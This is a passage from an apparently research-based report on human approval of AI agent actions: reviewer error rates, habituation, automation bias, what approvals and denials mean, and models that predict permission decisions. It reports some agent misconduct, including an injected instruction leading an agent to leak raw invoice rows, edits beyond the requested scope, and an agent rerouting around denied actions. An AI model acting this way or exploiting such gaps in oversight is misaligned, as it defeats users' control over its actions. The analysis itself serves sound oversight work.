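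In the three-band example, suppose reviewers deny the 20 harmful actions in the top band, and the agent repeats 5 of them in a form that scores 0.05. The bottom band now has 13 harmful actions among 805, and the false omission rate at a threshold of 0.30 rises from 1.0% to 1.6%. Reviewers still see the same 200 actions and deny the same 35, so the reviewed part of the log does not change. An agent that finds a safer alternative also leaves a denial followed by a low-scoring action, so someone has to look at the second action to tell the two cases apart.

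It is also easy to confuse changes in the agent with gaps in the labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which covers evaluating a model before deployment when both problems occur together, notes that hiding some labels can make the relationship between a case's features and its outcome appear to change. If harm becomes less frequent among reviewed database commands after an update, the new agent may be more careful, or the users who know databases best may have stopped reviewing those commands. An analyst who knows each command's probability of review before and after the update can separate the two explanations.

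## Experiments on how well people judge approval requests

An analyst who knows each action's chance of review can correct for actions that nobody reviewed, but not for reviewers' mistakes. If people approve most of the harmful commands they see, those commands will be labeled harmless in the log, however the analyst weights it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how often people make such mistakes. In each one, the researchers knew the right answers in advance.

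### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published an experiment on permission prompts in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

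The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also says that the classifier alone caught 800 and the person alone caught 6, which determines the other two cells:

| | Person denied | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

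All of these commands were dangerous, so every block was correct. But an analyst who had only the log and used the human decisions as harm labels would count the 800 commands that only the classifier blocked as false alarms. The classifier's false alarm rate would then be 88% (800 of 910), and only 15% of its blocks would look correct. Its miss rate would appear to be 4% (6 of 143) instead of 11% (116 of 1,053), because the 110 commands that both allowed would count as harmless. A team that relied on these figures would raise the threshold and let more dangerous commands through.

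The table also shows that a second check by these testers would have added little. Letting either the classifier or the person stop a command would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. In the earlier cost example, asking about an action with a risk of 0.01 was worthwhile only if the reviewer caught at least 40% of harmful actions. With a reviewer who catches 13.6%, the expected cost per action is 0.63 for asking and 0.50 for allowing the action without asking.

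*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, compared with 0.6% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment. But combining their answers raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. A gate that asks people about the actions its classifier is uncertain about can miss the classifier's errors for the same reason.

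Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they wouldn't have lost any of their own work if a command deleted a folder. Developers working on their own projects might look more carefully at destructive commands, but they might also be in more of a hurry.

The experiment measures only how many dangerous commands were stopped, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, or how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. It also does not say how many different commands it used. If it repeated a small set, the classifier's 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 independent cases.

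### Attention over a long session

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits habituation, in which people pay less attention after repeated, mostly harmless prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that earlier research on security warnings found that repeated exposure reduces attention, and they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

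Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, in which case habituation explains only part of the difference. Habituation also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

In a log, a harmful command is then more likely to look harmless if it came late in a session. If a new version of an agent works for longer and makes more requests per session, users may deny fewer of them even though the agent's actions are no safer. An analyst who stores each request's position in the session can at least compare requests from the same stage.

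### What the prompt shows

Some mistakes result less from inattention than from prompts that leave out the reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

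The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four versions of the approval prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
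| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version describes the combined effect of the action and the steps before it (for example, that the attachment contains raw invoice rows) and links to the steps that support this description. It does not include a judgment on whether the action breaks the user's instructions.

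Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganising the same information lowered unsafe approvals by another 7.9 percentage points after adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios. However, the 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the true effect could be zero. The analysis was also exploratory and not preregistered. When the violation depended on several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two versions.

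The consequence statements in the experiment were always correct. In a real system, a program has to work them out, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong statement could mislead reviewers.

The four versions also differ in how well a person's decision indicates whether a request is harmful. With the short description, people denied 45% of harmful requests and 8.3% of harmless ones, so harmful requests were 5.4 times as likely to be denied. With the fullest prompt, they denied 75.8% and 14.2%, a ratio of 5.3, so a denial was no stronger as evidence of harm. An approval became much stronger evidence that a request was harmless, because harmless requests were 3.6 times as likely as harmful ones to be approved, up from 1.7 times with the short description.

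Even with the short description, the volunteers caught 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They knew their job was to review requests. Half of the requests were malicious, and they made only 12 decisions. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to everyday use of an agent. The participants, tasks and commands also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to harmful requests being rarer.

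### Rules written in advance

People might make better decisions if they set rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

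One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The remaining participants first wrote a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
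|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved, when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from automated review was 14.5 points, but it was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Protection was weaker mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests. Users had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group.

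The higher approval rate may partly be a selection effect, because people who wrote "never" for an action no longer saw prompts for it. But if the group had otherwise behaved like the per-action approval group, removing those prompts could have raised its approval rate to only about 50%, well below the observed 67%. Yan's experiment can't establish what caused the rest. Yan also recruited some participants only for the group with rules, after random assignment had ended. Among the participants recruited before then, the difference from per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them had written rules.

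The automated-review group most closely resembles a gate with a risk classifier. Seven of the model's ten referrals concerned actions that the user had not requested, but participants approved 46% of those actions. If a referral counted as justified only when participants denied the action, only about 41% of the referrals would look justified.

Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The task did not require the call, but a user who thinks it would help can authorise it when asked. Yan's labels show only whether an action went beyond the original request, not whether the user wanted it.

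People's clicks on approval requests do not reliably show even what they want. Before the simulation, participants had said how the assistant should handle some of the same actions. In the group that decided every action, the outcome matched these earlier answers only 75% of the time.

### How wrong labels distort a risk score

Suppose people deny a share *a* of harmful actions and a share *b* of harmless ones. If an action has a true probability of harm *p*, the probability that someone denies it is

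d = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p.

Anthropic's testers provide a value for *a*, 0.136. For *b*, a rough value is 0.03, the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject according to the August announcement (an earlier figure was 7%). This assumes that nearly all of those prompts are harmless. The two values come from different settings, so the calculation is only an illustration:

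d = 0.03 + 0.106p.

A score that is perfectly calibrated to denials therefore gives a certainly harmful action 0.136 and a certainly harmless one 0.03. All other scores lie between these values. For the three bands in the running example, the scores would be:

| True risk | Score calibrated to denials |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 |
| 0.10 | 0.041 |
| 0.40 | 0.072 |

The gate would block nothing at a threshold of 0.30, but at the cost-based cutoff of 0.02 it would block everything, including actions that are certainly harmless. Yet a reliability diagram that used denials as labels would show every point on the diagonal, and ECE would be zero.

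The problem would not be visible in the overall numbers either, because users would deny about 35 of the 1,000 actions (3.5%), which happens to be close to the true base rate of harmful actions (4.3%). Only about 6 of those denials would be of harmful actions, and users would approve about 37 other harmful actions.

A single human decision is weak evidence of whether an action is harmful. If 1% of actions are harmful, then by Bayes' rule a denial raises the probability of harm to 4.4%, and an approval lowers it to 0.9%. Treating the approval as proof that the action was harmless would set the probability to zero.

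If *a* and *b* are the same for every kind of action, the order of the scores stays correct, and an analyst who knew both values could convert the threshold from 0.0196 to 0.0321. The new threshold would be barely above the bottom band's score of 0.0311, so a small error in the scores could put that band on the wrong side of it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules for counting emissions to notice.

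Such differences can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose people deny 30% of harmful file deletions, which look dangerous, but only 5% of harmful uploads, and 3% of harmless actions of either kind. A deletion with a true risk of 0.10 then gets a denial-based score of 0.057, while an upload with a true risk of 0.40 gets 0.038. The upload is four times as risky but has the lower score. No single conversion of the scores can fix this, because the two kinds of action need different conversions.

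### Estimating the harm rate from denials

The same equation applies to a whole log. If D is the overall denial rate and π the base rate of harm, then D = aπ + b(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (D − b) ÷ (a − b).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. At an approval gate, the person's decision corresponds to the test result.

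The correction works poorly when people deny harmful actions only slightly more often than harmless ones, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. Suppose users deny 3.05% of all actions and catch 13.6% of the harmful ones. If they deny 3% of harmless actions, the estimated harm rate is 0.05 ÷ 10.6, or about 0.5%. If they deny 2.5% of harmless actions, it is 0.55 ÷ 11.1, or about 5%. A difference of half a percentage point therefore changes the estimate about tenfold. If they deny 3.1% of harmless actions, the estimate is negative.

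The share of harmful actions that people catch matters too, and in Anthropic's experiment it varied with the number of earlier prompts. The estimates for an observed denial rate of 3.05% are:

| Harmless actions denied | 17% of harmful actions denied | 13.6% denied | 5% denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 22% |
| 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

A large log reduces only the random error in the observed denial rate. With 10,000 independent decisions, that error alone gives the 0.5% estimate a margin of about ±3.2 percentage points. A million decisions reduce the margin to ±0.3 points, but an error of 0.05 points in *b* would still shift the estimate by about half a point. To measure *b* that precisely, a team would need human decisions on about 450,000 actions known to be harmless. The team could estimate the harm rate directly, with much less effort, by carefully labelling a random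 sample of a few thousand actions.

The correction is more stable when reviewers are more accurate. With the fullest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people denied 75.8% of harmful requests and 14.2% of harmless ones. At those rates, an error of half a percentage point in *b* would shift the estimate by about 0.8 points when harmful requests are rare, compared with 4.5 points in the example above. But a team would have to measure both rates on its own traffic rather than use these, because half of the requests in that experiment were malicious.

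### When reviewers see the classifier's verdict

The calculations so far assume that people make the same mistakes whatever the classifier decides. That may not hold if the prompt shows the classifier's verdict, because of anchoring or automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an initial suggestion, whatever its source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

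Researchers can measure automation bias by asking people for a judgement, showing them a system's advice and letting them change their answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure that counts how often wrong advice leads someone to abandon a correct first judgement. Researchers can also compare people who see advice with people who do not. This second design is closer to an approval prompt that displays the verdict from the start, because committing to an answer first can itself reduce people's reliance on advice.

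Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, made such a comparison with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker had already judged the same sentences. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, the kind of case that a gate would refer to a person. The fact-checker was right about 60.5% of them. Separate groups worked without help or saw different parts of its output:

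| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in the row.) When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did significantly worse on the sentences it had misjudged, despite repeated warnings that it could be wrong. They also did worse on these sentences when they saw the verdict with a confidence score. With the verdict alone, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. Showing quotations without a verdict improved people's judgments when the AI was right and did not measurably worsen them when it was wrong.

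Overall accuracy changed little, but people agreed with the AI on roughly 74% of the sentences when they saw its reasoning and verdict, compared with roughly 58% without help. An analyst who used the assisted answers as labels would conclude that the AI was right about 74% of the time, when it was right only 60.5% of the time. In an approval log, displaying the classifier's verdict can similarly make the classifier look more accurate than it is, a problem that shadow mode avoids.

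With practice, people who worked without help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences by a later round. But on the low-confidence sentences, showing these more experienced people the AI's verdict and confidence together with its supporting material lowered their overall accuracy. A bonus for accurate answers had made no measurable difference in an earlier round.

Xu and colleagues tested less leading help, which showed people the model's two most likely answers with an explanation for each. On questions where the model was unsure, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The display did not appear to mislead people, but it did little to help them catch the model's errors.

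The effort required to disagree also affects people's answers. Beck and colleagues required a random half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones. An approval prompt that asks for an explanation only after a denial could have the same effects. Participants with a more favourable view of AI also accepted more wrong suggestions, and people who choose to use coding agents probably have a more favourable view than average. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much worse they did than they would have without them.

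People can also trust automated advice too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. The equivalent at an approval gate is a user who overrides a correct block. In the paper's experiment, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public identified military targets, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets relied on the advice more appropriately than the public did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, but they did not assign training at random.

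Many experiments on automation bias use participants with no stake in the task, which may exaggerate the effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine that found it also did this, but their evidence was much weaker. Developers who approve commands in their own projects resemble these experts in some ways, but they judge many more routine requests, often while concentrating on something else.

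## What developers say their approvals mean

Experiments can count how often people approve harmful requests, but they reveal less about why. The reason matters to anyone who uses the log, because an approval from a developer who read the command and judged it safe is evidence about the command, while an approval given because the command would run in a sandbox is evidence mainly about the sandbox. Researchers have begun to ask developers why they approve requests, but the answers are limited by how well developers know their own habits.

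### What goes into a decision

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the same patterns appeared in a larger group. Most of the interviewees used agents daily. The researchers turned recurring interview answers into survey options, and 107 respondents answered the questions about permissions:

| Type of request or situation | Effect on permission | Respondents who said so |
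|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly limited access | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Trusted tool or vendor | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Action that does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
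| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

Several of these factors concern the circumstances more than the command. A developer may approve a deletion in a disposable test environment and deny the same command on a company server, and both decisions can be right. If the audit record omits the environment, the two decisions seem contradictory.

How closely people check requests also varies. About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A third had become less careful over time, and about as many watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Deadlines can override these habits. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the agent's work, tested the result and shipped it.

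Respondents described their own habits, and their answers aren't fully consistent. While 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. Salerno and colleagues had no logs to compare with the answers. The volunteers, recruited through professional contacts and social media, may also have stronger views about permissions than most developers.

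### Why repeated approvals are weak evidence of preference

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another often approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. Trust, habit and haste can all produce the same run of approvals in a log, so Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. A developer who approves a test command twenty times may have thought about it only the first time.

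Even a considered approval may authorise less than the logged permission allows. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and the agent changed others as well. A record of permissions would not show that those extra edits were unauthorised.

Some products let users choose how long an approval lasts. Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish approval of one action from permission for a session or longer, and Anthropic documents separate decision-source values for temporary and permanent user approvals. The user's choice shows whether an approval is meant to cover future actions, but not how carefully the user considered those actions.

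### What a single "denied" field hides

Denials are ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues distinguish denying one action from rejecting a whole approach. A user who denies an agent's request to read a password file might object only to reading the file, or to anything that requires the password. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether its new method respected the limits the refusals were meant to set.

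Suppose a user denies a command that deletes old remote branches, and the agent then deletes a shorter list through the hosting site's interface. If the user objected because the original list included a colleague's branch, the second attempt may be what they wanted. If they meant that the agent should leave the server alone, the second attempt is unauthorised. A log that records only "denied" has the same entry in both cases. An analyst who labels the first action harmful and the second harmless would be wrong about the second if the user wanted the server left alone.

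Developers may also deny an action because they would rather do it themselves, so a denial does not necessarily show that the action was harmful. Another interviewee said they would probably install drivers or change system settings themselves. The one who had refused Codex's requests preferred to carry out justified deletions personally.

Users often can't express such differences in the prompt. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and the default version of the agent Manus offer only "allow" and "deny". Unless users are asked a follow-up question, an analyst has to infer the scope of a denial from what the user did next.

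### Careful code review and careless approval

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 to test whether those who check an agent's code closely are equally strict about its actions. The researchers asked how much of the generated code each developer reviewed carefully, and how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to the internet.

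Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. This gap could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial real difference.

The 61% is a share of developers, so it is little help in estimating the share of approvals that nobody read. It also combines seven types of action. For each type, between 21% and 36% of all respondents said they often approved without close review, and the figure was lowest for reading secrets. Wu and colleagues point out that skipping a close review can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. They did not ask which actions the developers' settings approved automatically.

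Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. To judge an approval request, they must instead predict the effects of a command that has not run yet, and those effects may never appear in the code.

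Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers who knew of such problems may rely more on watching the agent and interrupting it, but a one-time survey can't establish this.

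Among developers, 65% gave the agent's misunderstanding of the task as a reason for interrupting it, while only 34% named a risky or destructive command. If developers deny actions for similar reasons, a score fitted to their denials will partly measure how often the agent misunderstands its user.

Other developers approve now and check later. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found that developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. For someone who works this way, approving a command may mean only that the agent can continue until the tests run. Tests that can catch a broken function are unlikely to reveal that a command copied a password to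 another server.

### Missing and uninformative prompts

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, mostly from GitHub, of agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

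User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, actions went through on automatic approval, including cases where users had turned on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent run everything without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not contain enough information for the user to decide. Six reports appear to belong to both groups, since the two counts add up to 111.

The two problems appear differently in the logs. In YOLO mode no person makes a decision, and the record should show that. Claude Code's telemetry would still list an "accept", so an analyst has to use the source field to exclude these automatic approvals. With an uninformative prompt, a person does decide, but without a good basis. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent execute whatever code is in that file. In another of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Codex displayed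 a long one-line script, along with an option never to ask again about the editing command inside it.

These counts can't be turned into error rates. The collection contains no approvals that went well, so 105 out of 290 is not the chance that an approval leads to harm. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a small unwanted edit, and they can't report a leak they never noticed. In 8% of the reports where the user's awareness was known, the affected user remained unaware, and security researchers made the report. The reports also aren't reliable evidence of users' motives. Zhong and colleagues attribute YOLO mode to fatigue from hundreds of prompts, which is plausible, but a user might also choose it because the work is easy to replace.

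### Four meanings of an approval

An approval can mean that the user checked the action and agreed, trusted it without reading, could not tell whether it was safe, or wanted the prompt gone. Response time, whether the user opened the details, and a stated reason can each help to separate these meanings:

| Meaning | Response time | Opened details | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked and agreed | Usually long enough to read the request | Often | Can refer to the action itself |
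| Trusted without reading | Short | Rarely | Can name the sandbox, a backup or past experience |
| Could not tell | Often long | Often | Can admit uncertainty, if the prompt offers that option |
| Wanted the prompt gone | Short | Rarely | Probably the quickest answer available |

The entries are expectations, since none of these studies matched developers' reasons to their logged clicks. Response time and whether a developer opened the details should separate those who looked at the request from those who didn't. Neither can show whether a developer who looked understood the request, or why another didn't look. Asking developers for their reasons might, but those trying to get past the prompt will also want to get past the question.

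Response times can be informative, as hospital records show. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) analysed 66,049 alerts that reminded physicians to reassess patients' urinary catheters. Physicians dismissed 91% of the alerts, and they dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

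A fast dismissal suggests that the physician did not read the alert that time, but the decision may still have been right. The same message reappeared whenever the physician reopened the patient's record, until they dealt with it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also cautions that overriding an alert can reflect a duplicate message or a justified clinical decision rather than inattention. At an approval gate, two seconds may be enough to review a familiar test command but not a thirty-line script. A long delay is weaker evidence of whether the user read the request, because they may have been away. Anthropic offers traces that record how long an action waited for a permission decision, but they are off by default.

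Records of whether someone opened the details have similar limits. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, physicians went straight from an alert to the patient's record in 34% of 616 cases. The figure was 28% for alerts that only gave information and 55% for those that recommended a medication. Someone who opens nothing may have ignored the alert, or the alert may have contained everything they needed.

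Even an approval that someone checked is a judgement that another reviewer might disagree with. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement about which of 125 agent actions were risky, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Facts can settle some disagreements, such as whether a branch held work that existed nowhere else, but others depend on how much risk a person is willing to accept.

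Separating the meanings is still worthwhile. Suppose 1% of actions are harmful, and users who read a request deny half of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. An approval after reading then lowers the probability of harm to about 0.5%, while an approval without reading leaves it at 1%.

Keeping only the slow approvals as labels would create another selective labels problem, because people look longer at deletions and unexpected requests. The remaining labels would contain too few routine commands, including any harmful ones that looked routine. Unread approvals should count as missing labels, and a random audit can estimate how many of those actions were harmful.

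## Models that learn from past permission decisions

Several research systems use stored approvals and denials to predict a user's next decision, so that an agent can interrupt less often. Each logged decision becomes a training example, with a description of the request as the input and the user's answer as the label. The model therefore learns to predict whether a user would deny a request, not whether the request is harmful. Researchers test the model by hiding some of the stored decisions and counting how many it predicts correctly. This test is easy to run because it needs no harm labels, but it also counts a prediction as correct when the user's decision was a mistake.

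### Predicting which data people will share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on requests for personal data. They recruited 205 people in the United States, later excluding two, and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions in which the assistant needed permission to pass data to tools, such as a travel booking service. For each type of data, the participant could choose to always share it, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it. Five of the 20 questions included data that the tool did not need, and every question came with a warning that this could happen.

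An entry in a user's history records the user's request to the assistant, the tool requesting the data, the type of data and the user's decision. In one example, the user asks for last year's tax filing, a tax tool requests their Social Security number, and the user denies the tool's request. The entry does not record whether the tool needed the number.

The researchers compared three ways of using these histories:

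- In-context learning puts one user's past decisions into the prompt of a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The prompt also describes the user's age group, education, sex, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. The model predicts "allow" or "deny" and states its confidence.
- Collaborative filtering, a method from recommendation systems, learns from users with similar histories. It represents each user and each kind of request as a list of numbers, and adjusts the lists so that users who made similar decisions end up close together. Combining a user's list with a request's list gives a score, and a score above a cutoff counts as "allow". The method can't handle a type of data that nobody has decided on yet.
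- The hybrid adds collaborative filtering's most confident predictions, which cover 35% of requests, to the language model's prompt as further examples. Adding all the predictions made the hybrid less accurate.

For the test, Wu and colleagues kept only the "always" and "never" answers and dropped people who gave such answers to fewer than five questions. That left 7,563 decisions by 181 people. They split the questions into five parts and predicted the answers in each part from those in the other four.

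| | Collaborative filtering | In-context learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all requests | 83.3% | 84.4% | 85.1% |
| Share of users' refusals that the model would allow | 16.7% | 17.9% | 15.2% |
| Share of users' approvals that the model would refuse | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| Accuracy with a strict confidence cutoff | 95.8% | 89.9% | 94.4% |
| Share of requests above that cutoff | 27.3% | 18.8% | 25.9% |

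Users chose to share in 69% of these decisions, so a program that always shared would be 69% accurate. The hybrid is about 16 points more accurate. Without any history, it was 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than always sharing, although it refused most of what users refused. Past answers to between one and four questions raised its accuracy to 77.7%. The hybrid is only 0.7 points more accurate than in-context learning alone, a difference about as large as the variation between parts of the test.

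The hybrid would have shared data in about 4,820 cases, and in roughly 350 of them (7%) the user had said never to share it. It would have refused in about 2,740 cases, 28% of them needlessly. It was often too cautious with sensitive data. For example, it refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that users would have allowed.

The hybrid's accuracy also varied between users, averaging 97.6% for the fifth it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. It correctly predicted 49% of the decisions of one person, who generally shared data for travel and health but refused to share it for finance and shopping.

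A confidence cutoff reduces errors by leaving more decisions to the user. Out of 1,000 requests, the hybrid with its strict cutoff would decide 259, get about 15 of them wrong and pass 741 to the user. It would have been right on about 82% of those 741. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better than the hybrid when deciding a similar share of requests. Wu and colleagues appear to have picked these cutoffs from the test results, which would make the figures somewhat too favorable.

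The test also left out the harder cases. Only about 45% of answers to requests for data that the tool needed were "always" or "never". In the rest, participants wanted the assistant to ask again, perhaps because their answer depended on details they expected to change. A deployed assistant would face these requests too. Also, nobody's data was at stake, and the opening privacy questions may have made participants more careful than usual.

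### How Hedwig decides when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval to suit each developer. It learns from the developer's decisions in two separate ways.

Hedwig stores the developer's corrections and instructions as short written notes, then adds the relevant ones to the agent's prompt when a similar task comes up. In a demonstration, the agent asked how to design a function, and the developer chose an option and explained what to preserve. In the next session, the agent received that note and did not ask again. Developers can also state rules in plain language. Hedwig classifies each rule as guidance or as a hard constraint, such as a ban on editing production settings, and asks the developer to confirm. The program enforces hard constraints regardless of the language model's output.

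The other method is a logistic regression that predicts approval from 13 features, including the size of the change, how much code it could affect, security sensitivity, and earlier approvals and denials. Its initial weights come from the designers' assumptions, and each new decision adjusts them slightly. Unlike with a risk score, a high value favours letting the action run. In the demonstration, actions above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary for later inspection, and Hedwig stopped to ask about those below 0.20. Hard constraints, certain milestones and the agent's uncertainty can also trigger a question.

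The middle band is very permissive. If the score were a calibrated probability of approval, actions scored 0.25 would run even though the developer would deny three in four of them. That may be acceptable for a file edit that version control can undo, but not for deleting branches on a server. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig does not yet account for reversibility.

Hedwig also infers that a developer wants fewer questions once they have approved at least 90% of requests. Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts in manual mode, so a typical user might meet this threshold, even if they approve out of habit. Salerno and colleagues warn against drawing this inference from repeated approvals. Hedwig reduces the risk by still checking plans that touch security-sensitive files, and developers can withdraw trust from one area of the code without resetting everything else.

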